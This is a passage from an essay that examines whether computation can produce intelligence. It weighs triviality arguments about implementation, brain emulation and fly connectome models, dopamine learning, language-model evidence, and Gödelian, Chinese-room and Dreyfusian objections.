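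Simulating something does not always produce the real thing. The philosopher John Searle remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. But a simulated chess player makes real chess moves, and a simulated mathematician's proof is as good as any other. A computer can produce moves and proofs by calculating because they are information, but it cannot produce water that way. So if intelligence consists in what a system can work out and do, as it does for Legg and Hutter, a simulation of an intelligent system is itself intelligent if it is fast enough and has the right connections to the world.

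The three-premise argument requires only the production reading, and only for intelligence in this behavioural sense. The identity reading is a much stronger claim about the nature of the human mind, and the argument would still hold if that claim were false. An engineer can build a machine that outperforms every scientist without showing that scientists think the way it does.

### Rocks, walls and gates

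One objection to all three readings is that whether something computes depends on how people choose to look at it. If so, the premise may not describe machines or brains at all.

The objection starts from a simple account on which a physical system runs a program if someone can pair its physical states with the program's states so that the two sequences match. A rock in the morning sun might warm from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we pair T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock has run through 0, 1, 0, 1, the same sequence as a circuit that flips back and forth between two states. In 1988 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam generalised this into an argument that every ordinary object implements every finite program that has no inputs or outputs. Searle argued that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the word processor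 WordStar. If a wall runs every program, the claim that the brain runs one is trivial.

A simple electronic circuit has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a high or low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
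| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| **Function** | | **AND** | **OR** |

Consider a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the circuit is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the circuit's physics favours either reading.

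### The replies from causes and mechanisms

Chalmers replied to Putnam that a matching sequence of states is not enough. Each physical state must cause the next, and the pattern must also hold for states the system could have been in but wasn't. The rock fails because the sun drives its temperature, and in the evening a rock at temperature T would not warm to T+1. Chalmers also requires separate parts of the program to correspond to separate parts of the object, which makes accidental matches very hard to find. A program with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and the object must behave correctly from every one of them, while the wall's history provides only one path through them.

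The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Putnam starts with the finished computation and then divides up the object to fit it. To read a chess program's next move off a wall, someone would first have to work out the move without using the wall.

Chalmers's account still implies that everything computes something, since everything has causes and effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts this. On his view, the rock carries out a computation, though a very dull one, and differs from a laptop in which computations it performs. A contributor to *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment* replies that a computational description is justified only if it helps people to predict, explain or control something. Such a description is useful for a cash machine, which pays out only after a valid card and the right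 PIN.

Piccinini summarised his preferred definition in The Brains Blog's *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015). A computing system is a mechanism, meaning an organised set of parts with functions to perform, and one of its functions is to manipulate medium-independent states according to a rule. A rock has no functions, so it does not compute. This definition also allows for mistakes. A calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 has malfunctioned, whereas on a purely causal account it has correctly computed some other mathematical function.

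Neither reply settles whether the circuit is an AND gate or an OR gate, because both readings fit its causal structure and describe a working mechanism. The ambiguity is real, but it is only about which voltage to call 1. Both engineers agree that the output is high only when both inputs are high. If they wire the circuit to a bank vault lock that opens on a high voltage, and give each of two managers a key that sends a high voltage to one input, the door will open only when both managers turn their keys.

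### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, revived the objection in a new form in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that computation is a description, never an intrinsic physical process, and that it depends on a "mapmaker", a conscious agent who decides which physical states count as which symbols. He accepts that circuits settle into stable states by themselves, as when a transistor holds at five volts, but denies that this makes those states symbols. Somebody has to assign them to a finite alphabet, an act he calls alphabetization.

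Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Read with one key, the series is a melody. With others, it is the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. The physics doesn't determine which reading is correct. Lerchner directs this point against Piccinini in particular, arguing that the mechanism supplies the physical states but "The mapmaker must provide the alphabet." He concludes that if computation presupposes a conscious mapmaker, consciousness has to come first, and no program can generate it, however complex. He thinks expecting otherwise mistakes a map for the territory, and notes that a graphics processor can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose.

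A mechanist can answer that Lerchner confuses what a symbol means with which symbol it is. The melody example shows that voltages do not fix their own meaning, and Piccinini agrees, since on his account a computation needn't mean anything. Lerchner also argues that it is the mapmaker who treats 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol. But in a working chip, the next transistor responds to both in the same way. Engineers chose the thresholds, but the chip operates according to them whether or not anyone is observing it.

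Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner against the mechanists. If two physically different devices perform the same computation, they argue, the computation can't be identical to either device. It must be an abstract type, and someone has to decide which devices belong to it. But the same reasoning would make pumping depend on someone's classification. A heart and a steel pump are physically different, and "pump" is an abstract type, yet both move liquid whether or not anyone classifies them. Lerchner's own discussion of artificial hearts supports his position better. Artificial hearts pump blood but do not release the hormones that a natural heart does, so a copy that is exact in one respect can still leave out something important. He thinks a simulated brain leaves out experience.

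He may be right about that. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, extend Marr's scheme to five levels and find that the case for consciousness in current language models depends heavily on which level matters. Their illustrative estimates range from below 1% to about 80%. But they also treat consciousness and intelligence as separable in principle, and the first premise is about intelligence.

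### Interpretation and performance

Putnam's result is weakest where it would need to threaten that premise, because he claimed much less about systems with inputs and outputs. He claimed only that such a system implements every program that would give the same outputs for the same inputs. An observer could therefore describe a chess computer's internal workings in many ways, but the choice of description would not affect whether it wins. In Marr's terms, the triviality arguments raise problems for claims about the algorithmic level, but not for claims about a machine's physical inputs and outputs or its effects on the world.

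The objection is therefore most serious for the identity reading. If there were no fact about which algorithm a brain runs, it would be hard to maintain that a mind is a particular algorithm. The production reading, taken behaviourally, does not depend on there being such a fact.

Lerchner is committed to much the same view of performance. He insists that voltages alone drive a computer, which would carry out the same operations if its symbols referred to nothing. A machine's abilities therefore do not depend on anyone's interpretation of it. He expects developers to be able to build highly capable AGI, which he describes as a "highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool".

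His argument would limit what machines can do only if it also supported an abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites him for a related claim, that computational systems often rely on the very abstractions people credit them with generating. The output of machines can help settle whether they form new abstractions, but not whether a voltage is really a 1.

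## Reasons for holding that intelligence is computation

The first arguments that computation can produce intelligence were made when computers could do only a few narrow tasks, so they drew on brains and evolution. Neuroscience and working machines have since provided further evidence. Most of it supports this claim, which is the production reading of the first premise, and much less supports the stronger claim that human intelligence is itself a computation.

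### The emulation argument

Chalmers gives two arguments that people can build human-level AI. The first has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. The heart and the liver are machines in this sense, and biologists have found no sign that the brain is an exception.

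Chalmers bases the second premise on steady progress in simulating living things and on the bold form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, according to which a computer can simulate any physical process. Even if that unproved thesis is true, it doesn't justify "before long", because simulating every atom in a brain is far beyond any foreseeable computer. The premise therefore depends on whether a coarser description, such as a list of neurons and their connections, captures enough of what a brain does.

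The third premise is close to true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and, on his usage, an emulation reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard. An emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of the behaviour at some chosen level of detail, and a model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

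By itself, the argument supports only the simulation reading. Combined with the behavioural definition of intelligence, it also supports the production reading. It doesn't support the identity reading, because the same premises hold for a liver, and a perfect computer model of a liver would not show that livers compute. The argument also doesn't extend beyond human-level intelligence. As Chalmers points out, copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent, although an emulated brain could run on faster hardware.

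### The evolutionary argument

The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can too. Because evolution works without foresight, designers who can plan ahead should do it much faster.

A critic can answer that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a billion, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them. Human existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. In a 2012 analysis of this problem, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom looked for better evidence in other branches of the tree of life. Crows and apes both solve unfamiliar problems with tools, although their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. This suggests that evolution can produce a fairly high level of animal intelligence without much luck, but it does not explain the last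 step to human intelligence.

Chalmers addresses the role of luck by rewording the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks intelligence arose mainly by luck must then reject that premise openly. He also mentions that intelligence may have needed a history too complex for engineers to duplicate. Engineers may not have to duplicate it, just as aircraft designers did not have to repeat the evolution of feathers.

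The argument supports the claim that people can build something intelligent, but not that they can do it with a computer. Evolution produced brains made of living cells, and an engineer who grew an intelligent brain from cells in a laboratory would also satisfy the conclusion. Extending the conclusion to computers requires the further claim that what makes a brain intelligent doesn't depend on the material it is made of.

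### The physical symbol system hypothesis

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, makes a much more specific claim. Newell and Simon had by then spent twenty years writing problem-solving programs and comparing them with people. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns called symbols, combines them into larger structures called expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions.

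The symbols are useful because the system has two further abilities, designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. For example, a robot that contains the expression "book on table" might reach for the table when someone asks for the book. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out, as when the robot follows a stored instruction to lift the book.

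According to Newell and Simon's hypothesis, a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to behave with general intelligence. "Necessary" means that analysis will show every generally intelligent system, including a human being, to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, which is also short, general and open to refutation by evidence. They stressed that their claim went further than the universality of computers, because it specified what kind of machine an intelligent system must be.

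The early evidence for sufficiency came from their own programs. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, which they wrote with Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic. Researchers then spent decades trying to extend such methods to ordinary knowledge and perception, with far less success. Neural networks were the systems that eventually became general, and their abilities come from training rather than from hand-written rules about symbols.

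Neural networks run on digital computers, which are physical symbol systems, so their success literally confirms the half of the hypothesis that says such a system can be sufficient for intelligence. But few of the numbers inside a network resemble the expressions that Newell and Simon had in mind, and neurons don't obviously contain such expressions either, which weakens the case that a physical symbol system is necessary. The sufficiency claim is a version of the production reading, while the necessity claim is closer to the identity reading.

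### Knowledge, reasoning and purpose

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends a looser version of the same idea that doesn't depend on any particular design. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, divides intelligence into knowledge, reasoning and purpose and offers a physical account of each:

- Knowledge consists of patterns in matter or energy that stand in systematic relations to the world, to logical and mathematical truths and to one another.
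- Reasoning consists of physical operations that transform those patterns while preserving the relations.
- Purpose is the control of operations by the difference between how things are and a goal state.

A car's navigation system has all three in a small way. Its stored map corresponds to the roads, its route calculation turns facts about individual roads into a fact about the whole journey, and it keeps issuing directions until the car's position matches the destination. None of this requires a soul or a special property of living tissue. Pinker calls AI an "existence proof" of the idea, since engineers know what they put into their machines.

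The account removes a reason for doubting the first premise, because purpose and knowledge had seemed the hardest things to find in matter. It supports production more directly than identity, since an explanation of how a system could reason need not describe how brains do it. A working aeroplane, similarly, shows how flight is possible but not how a bird flies. Pinker opposes the rest of the three-premise argument. He regards intelligence as a "contraption of gadgets" for particular kinds of problem, and calls it nonsensical to ask when AI will exceed human intelligence.

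### A learning algorithm in the brain

Support for the identity reading has to come from brains themselves. The best-known example concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method called temporal-difference learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the reward still to come. After each step, it calculates an error:

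error = reward just received + new estimate − old estimate

The program then raises or lowers its old estimate by a fraction of the error. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drink of juice worth 1. At first the program's estimate is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light raises the estimate from 0 to 1, which produces an error of 1 at the light. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

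The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys, as he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). At first the neurons fired in a burst when unexpected juice arrived. After the monkeys had been trained with a signal that predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. When the experimenters then withheld the juice, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003) used signals that predicted juice with different probabilities. The theory implies an error of 0.75 when juice arrives after a signal that predicts it with probability 0.25, and an error of 0.25 when the probability is 0.75. The neurons' response to the juice did shrink as the probability rose.

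The match is impressive because computer scientists designed the method to make programs learn, not to fit recordings from neurons. The match alone doesn't show that the neurons compute, since an equation can describe a process that doesn't compute anything, as Newton's laws describe the planets. But dopamine also changes the strength of connections between neurons, which is what an error signal is for. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats just as the rats received a reward they fully expected. The rats then learned about a cue they would normally have ignored as redundant.

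In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues disputed the standard account, arguing that dopamine in mice better fits an algorithm that works backwards from a reward to its likely causes. In Marr's terms, the researchers disagree about the algorithmic level but agree that there is an algorithm to find. The identity reading therefore has real support for one kind of learning, which is only a small part of human intelligence.

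### Simulating a fly

The fruit fly offers the best test so far of whether a wiring diagram captures enough of a brain to emulate it. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of about 127,000 neurons from a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses connecting them. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, which fade over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The team adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

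Researchers simulated a fly's brain and activated the neurons that taste sugar. A motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthparts fired in every run, but after they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. They also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its mouthparts, and checked by activating each type in living flies. Flies extended their mouthparts in response to 10 of the 11 types they had predicted would work, and to 4 of the other 95.

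Some of the model's mistakes come from its simplifications. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so a neuron that works by quieting an inhibitor has no effect. Another type of neuron seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) filled in unknown properties by giving a network the measured wiring of the fly's motion-vision system and training it to detect movement. Its individual neurons then responded much like the real ones, including those that detect the direction of movement.

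In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, cleans itself and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) explains that the brain model controls the body through a few neurons that act rather like a steering wheel and pedals. The walking itself comes from controllers that the developers trained to imitate real flies. More demonstrations followed in September, after the research institute Janelia and Google released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, described in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). One showed a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), the demonstration's maker admitted that the fly was overtrained on a single track and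 made little use of what it saw.

Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence in such cases. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the 302-neuron connectome of a worm to a simulated fly body and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. The team concluded that randomly connected neurons would have worked equally well, because all the learning took place in the added network.

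In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building their model without any training. They used fixed, hand-written rules to connect a network of 172,433 neurons to a simulated body. Twenty virtual flies with different starting conditions searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources.

| Condition | Average number of sources reached |
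|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Same number of connections per neuron, shuffled partners | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body (a centre for smell and learning) removed | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 |

The wiring matters, but less than the top row suggests. The hand-written rule calculates which way to turn from the difference in odour between left and right, and uses the network only for how strongly to approach or avoid. When Minnick and colleagues replaced that strength with a constant in a simpler arena, flies with shuffled wiring reached an average of 2.55 of 3 sources, and flies without a mushroom body reached all three. The connectome therefore supplied only the decision to approach the odour.

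The team also ran tests outside the body, in which seven of 15 pathways with known functions passed every criterion. One of the failures was the last link in the escape reflex, where real flies use direct electrical connections that the map doesn't record. The virtual flies could be trained to avoid an odour, but at first they learned to avoid it even if it was absent during the training. The learning became specific to the odour only after the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

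These results support the simulation reading for simple behaviour. They also give some support to the identity reading, since a model that ignores most of a neuron's chemistry and keeps only its connections and a firing rule still predicts many responses correctly. However, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, call wiring diagrams necessary but not sufficient, because they omit factors such as chemical state and changes in synapses over time. Modellers can in principle add these, but that requires more data and computing.

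Mapping a human brain is currently far too expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the price of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Researchers have also never recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so they lack the measurements to check a complete emulation. The second premise of the emulation argument is thus plausible for flies, but meeting it for people remains a distant prospect.

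### Language models as predictors of brain activity

Other researchers compare human brains with networks that nobody designed to resemble them. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) tested 43 language models against brain recordings from people reading or listening to sentences. They gave each model the same sentences, fitted a simple equation to predict brain activity from the activity of the model's units, and tested the equation on sentences they had held back. On one set of brain scans, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the data. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity more accurately.

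One explanation is that brains and language models both work by predicting words. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast with electrodes on their brains. The patients' brain activity contained information about the next word before they heard it.

Two later studies weakened the case. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth showed that models trained for other purposes, such as translation, can also contain features that predict brain activity well. The match may come from information that is useful for many language tasks, whether or not the brain predicts words. Feghhi and colleagues (2024) found a more basic problem in analyses of widely used data. Brain scans taken close together resemble each other, and some analyses had tested models on sentences from the same passages used to fit the equation relating the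 models to brain activity. In such tests, a trivial predictor based only on which scans were close together beat the language models.

At best, the recordings show that brains and models represent some of the same information about language. They don't show that the two use the same algorithm. Brains and models also learn from very different amounts of language, perhaps a hundred million words by age thirteen for a child and trillions for a large language model. The recordings are therefore modest evidence for the identity reading, and much weaker than the evidence from dopamine.

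### General-purpose machines

In his 2016 talk, Harris could point only to machines that were superhuman at single tasks. A critic could accept these examples and still deny that computation produces general intelligence. Pinker, who thinks computation explains intelligence, later wrote that AI succeeded only on problems that required "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning".

That description no longer fits. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from experts in more than a hundred subjects, including mathematics, medicine and ancient languages. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), which introduced the test, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the questions were selected for being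 ones that the leading models of the time got wrong, and because tools can help with looking things up and calculating. But a narrow program could not answer three-quarters of these questions with any set of tools. The same models also write software and, as later evidence shows, prove new theorems.

Language models are the strongest evidence for the production reading, because we know how their answers are produced at the lowest level. Each answer comes from a sequence of arithmetic operations on a digital computer, so computation produced whatever intelligence the answer displays. Brains provide less clear evidence, because researchers disagree about which of their electrical, chemical and mechanical processes matter for thought.

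For the same reason, the scores are little evidence on whether intelligence is identical to computation. Engineers trained these networks until they performed well, and performance doesn't reveal whether a person answering the same question goes through similar steps. Even the claim that computation can produce intelligence is not fully supported, because the abilities of current models are so uneven. Computation has produced a great deal of general intelligence, but not yet everything that people can do.

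### Prediction and compression

Training a network to predict text also makes it good at many other things, possibly because prediction, compression and intelligence are closely related.

The link between prediction and compression is exact. Using a predictor's probabilities, a coding method can store a message in almost exactly as many bits as the Shannon information it carries. If a text uses 32 different characters, a predictor that considers them all equally likely needs 5 bits per character, or 5,000 bits for 1,000 characters. A predictor that always gives the correct character a probability of one half needs only 1,000 bits. The recipient uses the same predictor to recover the text. Developers train language models to minimise the number of bits needed to encode text, so a better model is also a better compressor.

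The link with intelligence is less exact. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and a network trained to predict their products could in principle memorise them all. A method for multiplying takes far less space to store and also works for pairs that never appeared in training. Something similar holds for grammar, physics or a character's motives in a novel. The more varied the text, the more a predictor gains from finding the rules behind it.

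Genewein and colleagues connect this to AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, which combines an ideal predictor with a planner. Recent theoretical work shows that the predictor can do most of the planning, and that training a large enough network on varied enough data could in principle approach the ideal predictor. On this view, a language model is a rough, practical approximation of the ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so in its original form it can't treat itself as part of the world it predicts. A recent extension of the theory addresses this.

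*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) tested whether Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, could compress other kinds of data. Chinchilla reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, which was far larger than the files, but they still show that a predictor of text can pick up patterns in quite different kinds of data.

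*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about 30 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. Models that compressed new text into fewer bits scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.95 between compression and test scores. However, the study covered only language models, and more compute tends to improve both compression and test scores. An ordinary file compressor also finds patterns in text but can't answer questions about it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that prediction is a way to produce intelligence better than it supports the claim that intelligence is compression.

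An agent must also act on its predictions. Developers now train models to act by rewarding them for completing tasks, and many run them inside software that helps them plan. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how closely either method approaches AIXI's ideal planner, and they list robust planning among the things current models still do poorly.

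## Objections to intelligence as computation

Some critics of the first premise argue that computers can never do everything intelligent people do. Others accept that computers might, but deny that they would understand what they were doing. Only the first objection threatens the three-premise argument, because that argument is about what machines can work out and do. It would still hold if a machine cured diseases and proved theorems without understanding medicine or mathematics.

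### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds can exceed a limit that a theorem of logic sets on machines. Penrose later developed the argument in two books.

The theorem, which Gödel proved in 1931, concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Because the rules are mechanical, a computer can list a system's theorems one after another. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F cannot prove G. Since that is what G states, G is true.

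Lucas's argument has five steps:

1. Suppose a computer program could produce exactly the mathematical statements that Lucas can recognise as true. These statements are then the theorems of some formal system F.
2. F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G.
3. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. Lucas can therefore recognise a truth that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first step.
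5. The same reasoning works against any other program, so no program matches Lucas's mind.

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, Lucas must also know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all of Lucas's mathematical judgement, which nobody has written down and which may contain mistakes. Even the great logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, before Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

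Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their errors, and he restricts the argument to conclusions they regard as beyond doubt. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If human reasoning is such a system, people could be consistent and still be unable to prove it. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that people have a limitation much like a machine's. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true.

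The argument does concern performance, since it implies that people can establish truths that machines cannot. But the limit would be very narrow, because the argument guarantees only that each consistent machine has some sentence it cannot prove, and a machine with one more axiom could prove that sentence. The argument does not rule out a machine that is better than every mathematician at the problems mathematicians work on.

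Penrose's broader view is easier to test against evidence. As Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Penrose accepts that thought may be computational in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine could match. He believes that mathematical insight depends on this ability that Turing machines lack. But in 1996 a digital computer proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1930s, so at least some of what people call insight must be possible without it.

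### The Chinese room

The best-known objection to machine understanding comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His target was programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it answer that he didn't, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

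Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the rules a program. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that they are about restaurants. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that it doesn't understand the story either. He argued that a program works only on the form of symbols, and that this can't supply their meaning.

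**The systems reply.** The most common answer is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes him, the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A defender may answer that the man now contains a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem. Searle objects that this subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", while the English-speaking one knows what a hamburger is.

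But the man's ignorance of Chinese settles the matter only if people understand everything that happens inside them, and they don't understand everything that happens in their brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole in which each of a person's neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could amount to understanding English.

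The scale of the task also makes intuition a poor guide. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one fragment of text. A man who did one operation per second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years for each fragment, after memorising all the weights. Searle can fairly say that speed makes no difference in principle. But his thought experiment relies on people finding it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and nobody has a reliable sense of whether a process of that size could understand.

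**The robot reply.** Other critics accept that the program in the room understands nothing, but think this is because it is cut off from the world. They argue that if engineers put it in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would have causal links to real hamburgers. Searle answered, as quoted by Bishop and Nasuto, that this "adds nothing by way of understanding". The camera only sends more symbols into the room, and some of the symbols the man hands out happen to move the robot's arms. Searle also thought the reply conceded that thought depends on something besides manipulating symbols.

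A defender can accept the concession. Neurons in the visual part of the brain also receive only electrical pulses and have no direct contact with a hamburger. If those pulses can be about hamburgers because of their connections to eyes, hands and the world, it is unclear why a robot's signals could not be. Searle explained the difference by saying that brains have special causal powers that programs lack, but he did not identify those powers.

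### Performance without understanding

Even if every reply to Searle fails, his argument does not limit what computers can do. The thought experiment assumes that the answers from the room are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, and he agreed that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He denied only that running a program is enough for thought. Chalmers therefore sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence "wholly in terms of behaviour and behavioural dispositions", by which he means the physical outputs a system produces or would produce.

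Searle's objection still matters to people who want to know whether a machine means what it writes, or whether deleting it harms anyone, because they care about more than its outputs. Searle later described his conclusion in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument does not directly support this change, and that a program might produce understanding without consciousness.

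In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that a lack of understanding would cause mistakes, and so affect performance. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them purely from patterns in their messages. The octopus can manage small talk. But when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected any word with a thing.

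Within a few years, language models trained only on text gave sensible advice about bears and sticks. Their training data included far more than two people's messages, and some of it was written by people who know about bears. So the octopus may fail for lack of data, a much weaker limit than Bender and Koller wanted to show. Anyone who still maintains that such models understand nothing must either find another task at which they will fail or, like Searle, reject the idea that understanding shows in performance.

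### Rules, skill and common sense

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more testable objection. In a 1965 report and a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that human intelligence rests on skills and a background of common sense that nobody can write down as rules. A good driver changes gear without consulting a list of conditions, and a good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters and considers only a few moves there. Stating the background knowledge behind such judgements as rules would require further rules for deciding when each one is relevant, and then rules for applying those.

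The philosopher Jerry Fodor later gave the problem of relevance a mathematical form. When something changes, a reasoner must work out which beliefs to update, and any belief might be relevant to any other. Guerzhoy treats this as a claim that human-level thought may need more computation than any machine could carry out. He points out that Fodor did not claim that people always solve the problem exactly. If people rely on approximations, machines may be able to as well.

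Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time. Researchers made slow progress writing out common sense by hand, and computer chess succeeded by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which is not how people play. But his objection doesn't apply to neural networks in the same way, because they can learn a skill from examples without anyone stating the rules. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team trained a network, running on ordinary digital computers, to choose chess moves from the current position alone, without looking ahead. It reached grandmaster strength in fast online games, and its way of choosing moves is close to the immediate grasp of a position that Dreyfus described.

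In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also considered neural networks, and argued that a network would generalise from its experience as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. Current language models have no body, yet they handle unfamiliar requests over a very wide range of subjects. GPT-6 Astra even needed fewer moves than the human baseline in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. A follower of Dreyfus can reply that the models get their common sense from text written by people with bodies. That may explain how the models acquired common sense, but it is no reason to think they lack it.

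### Perception and the body

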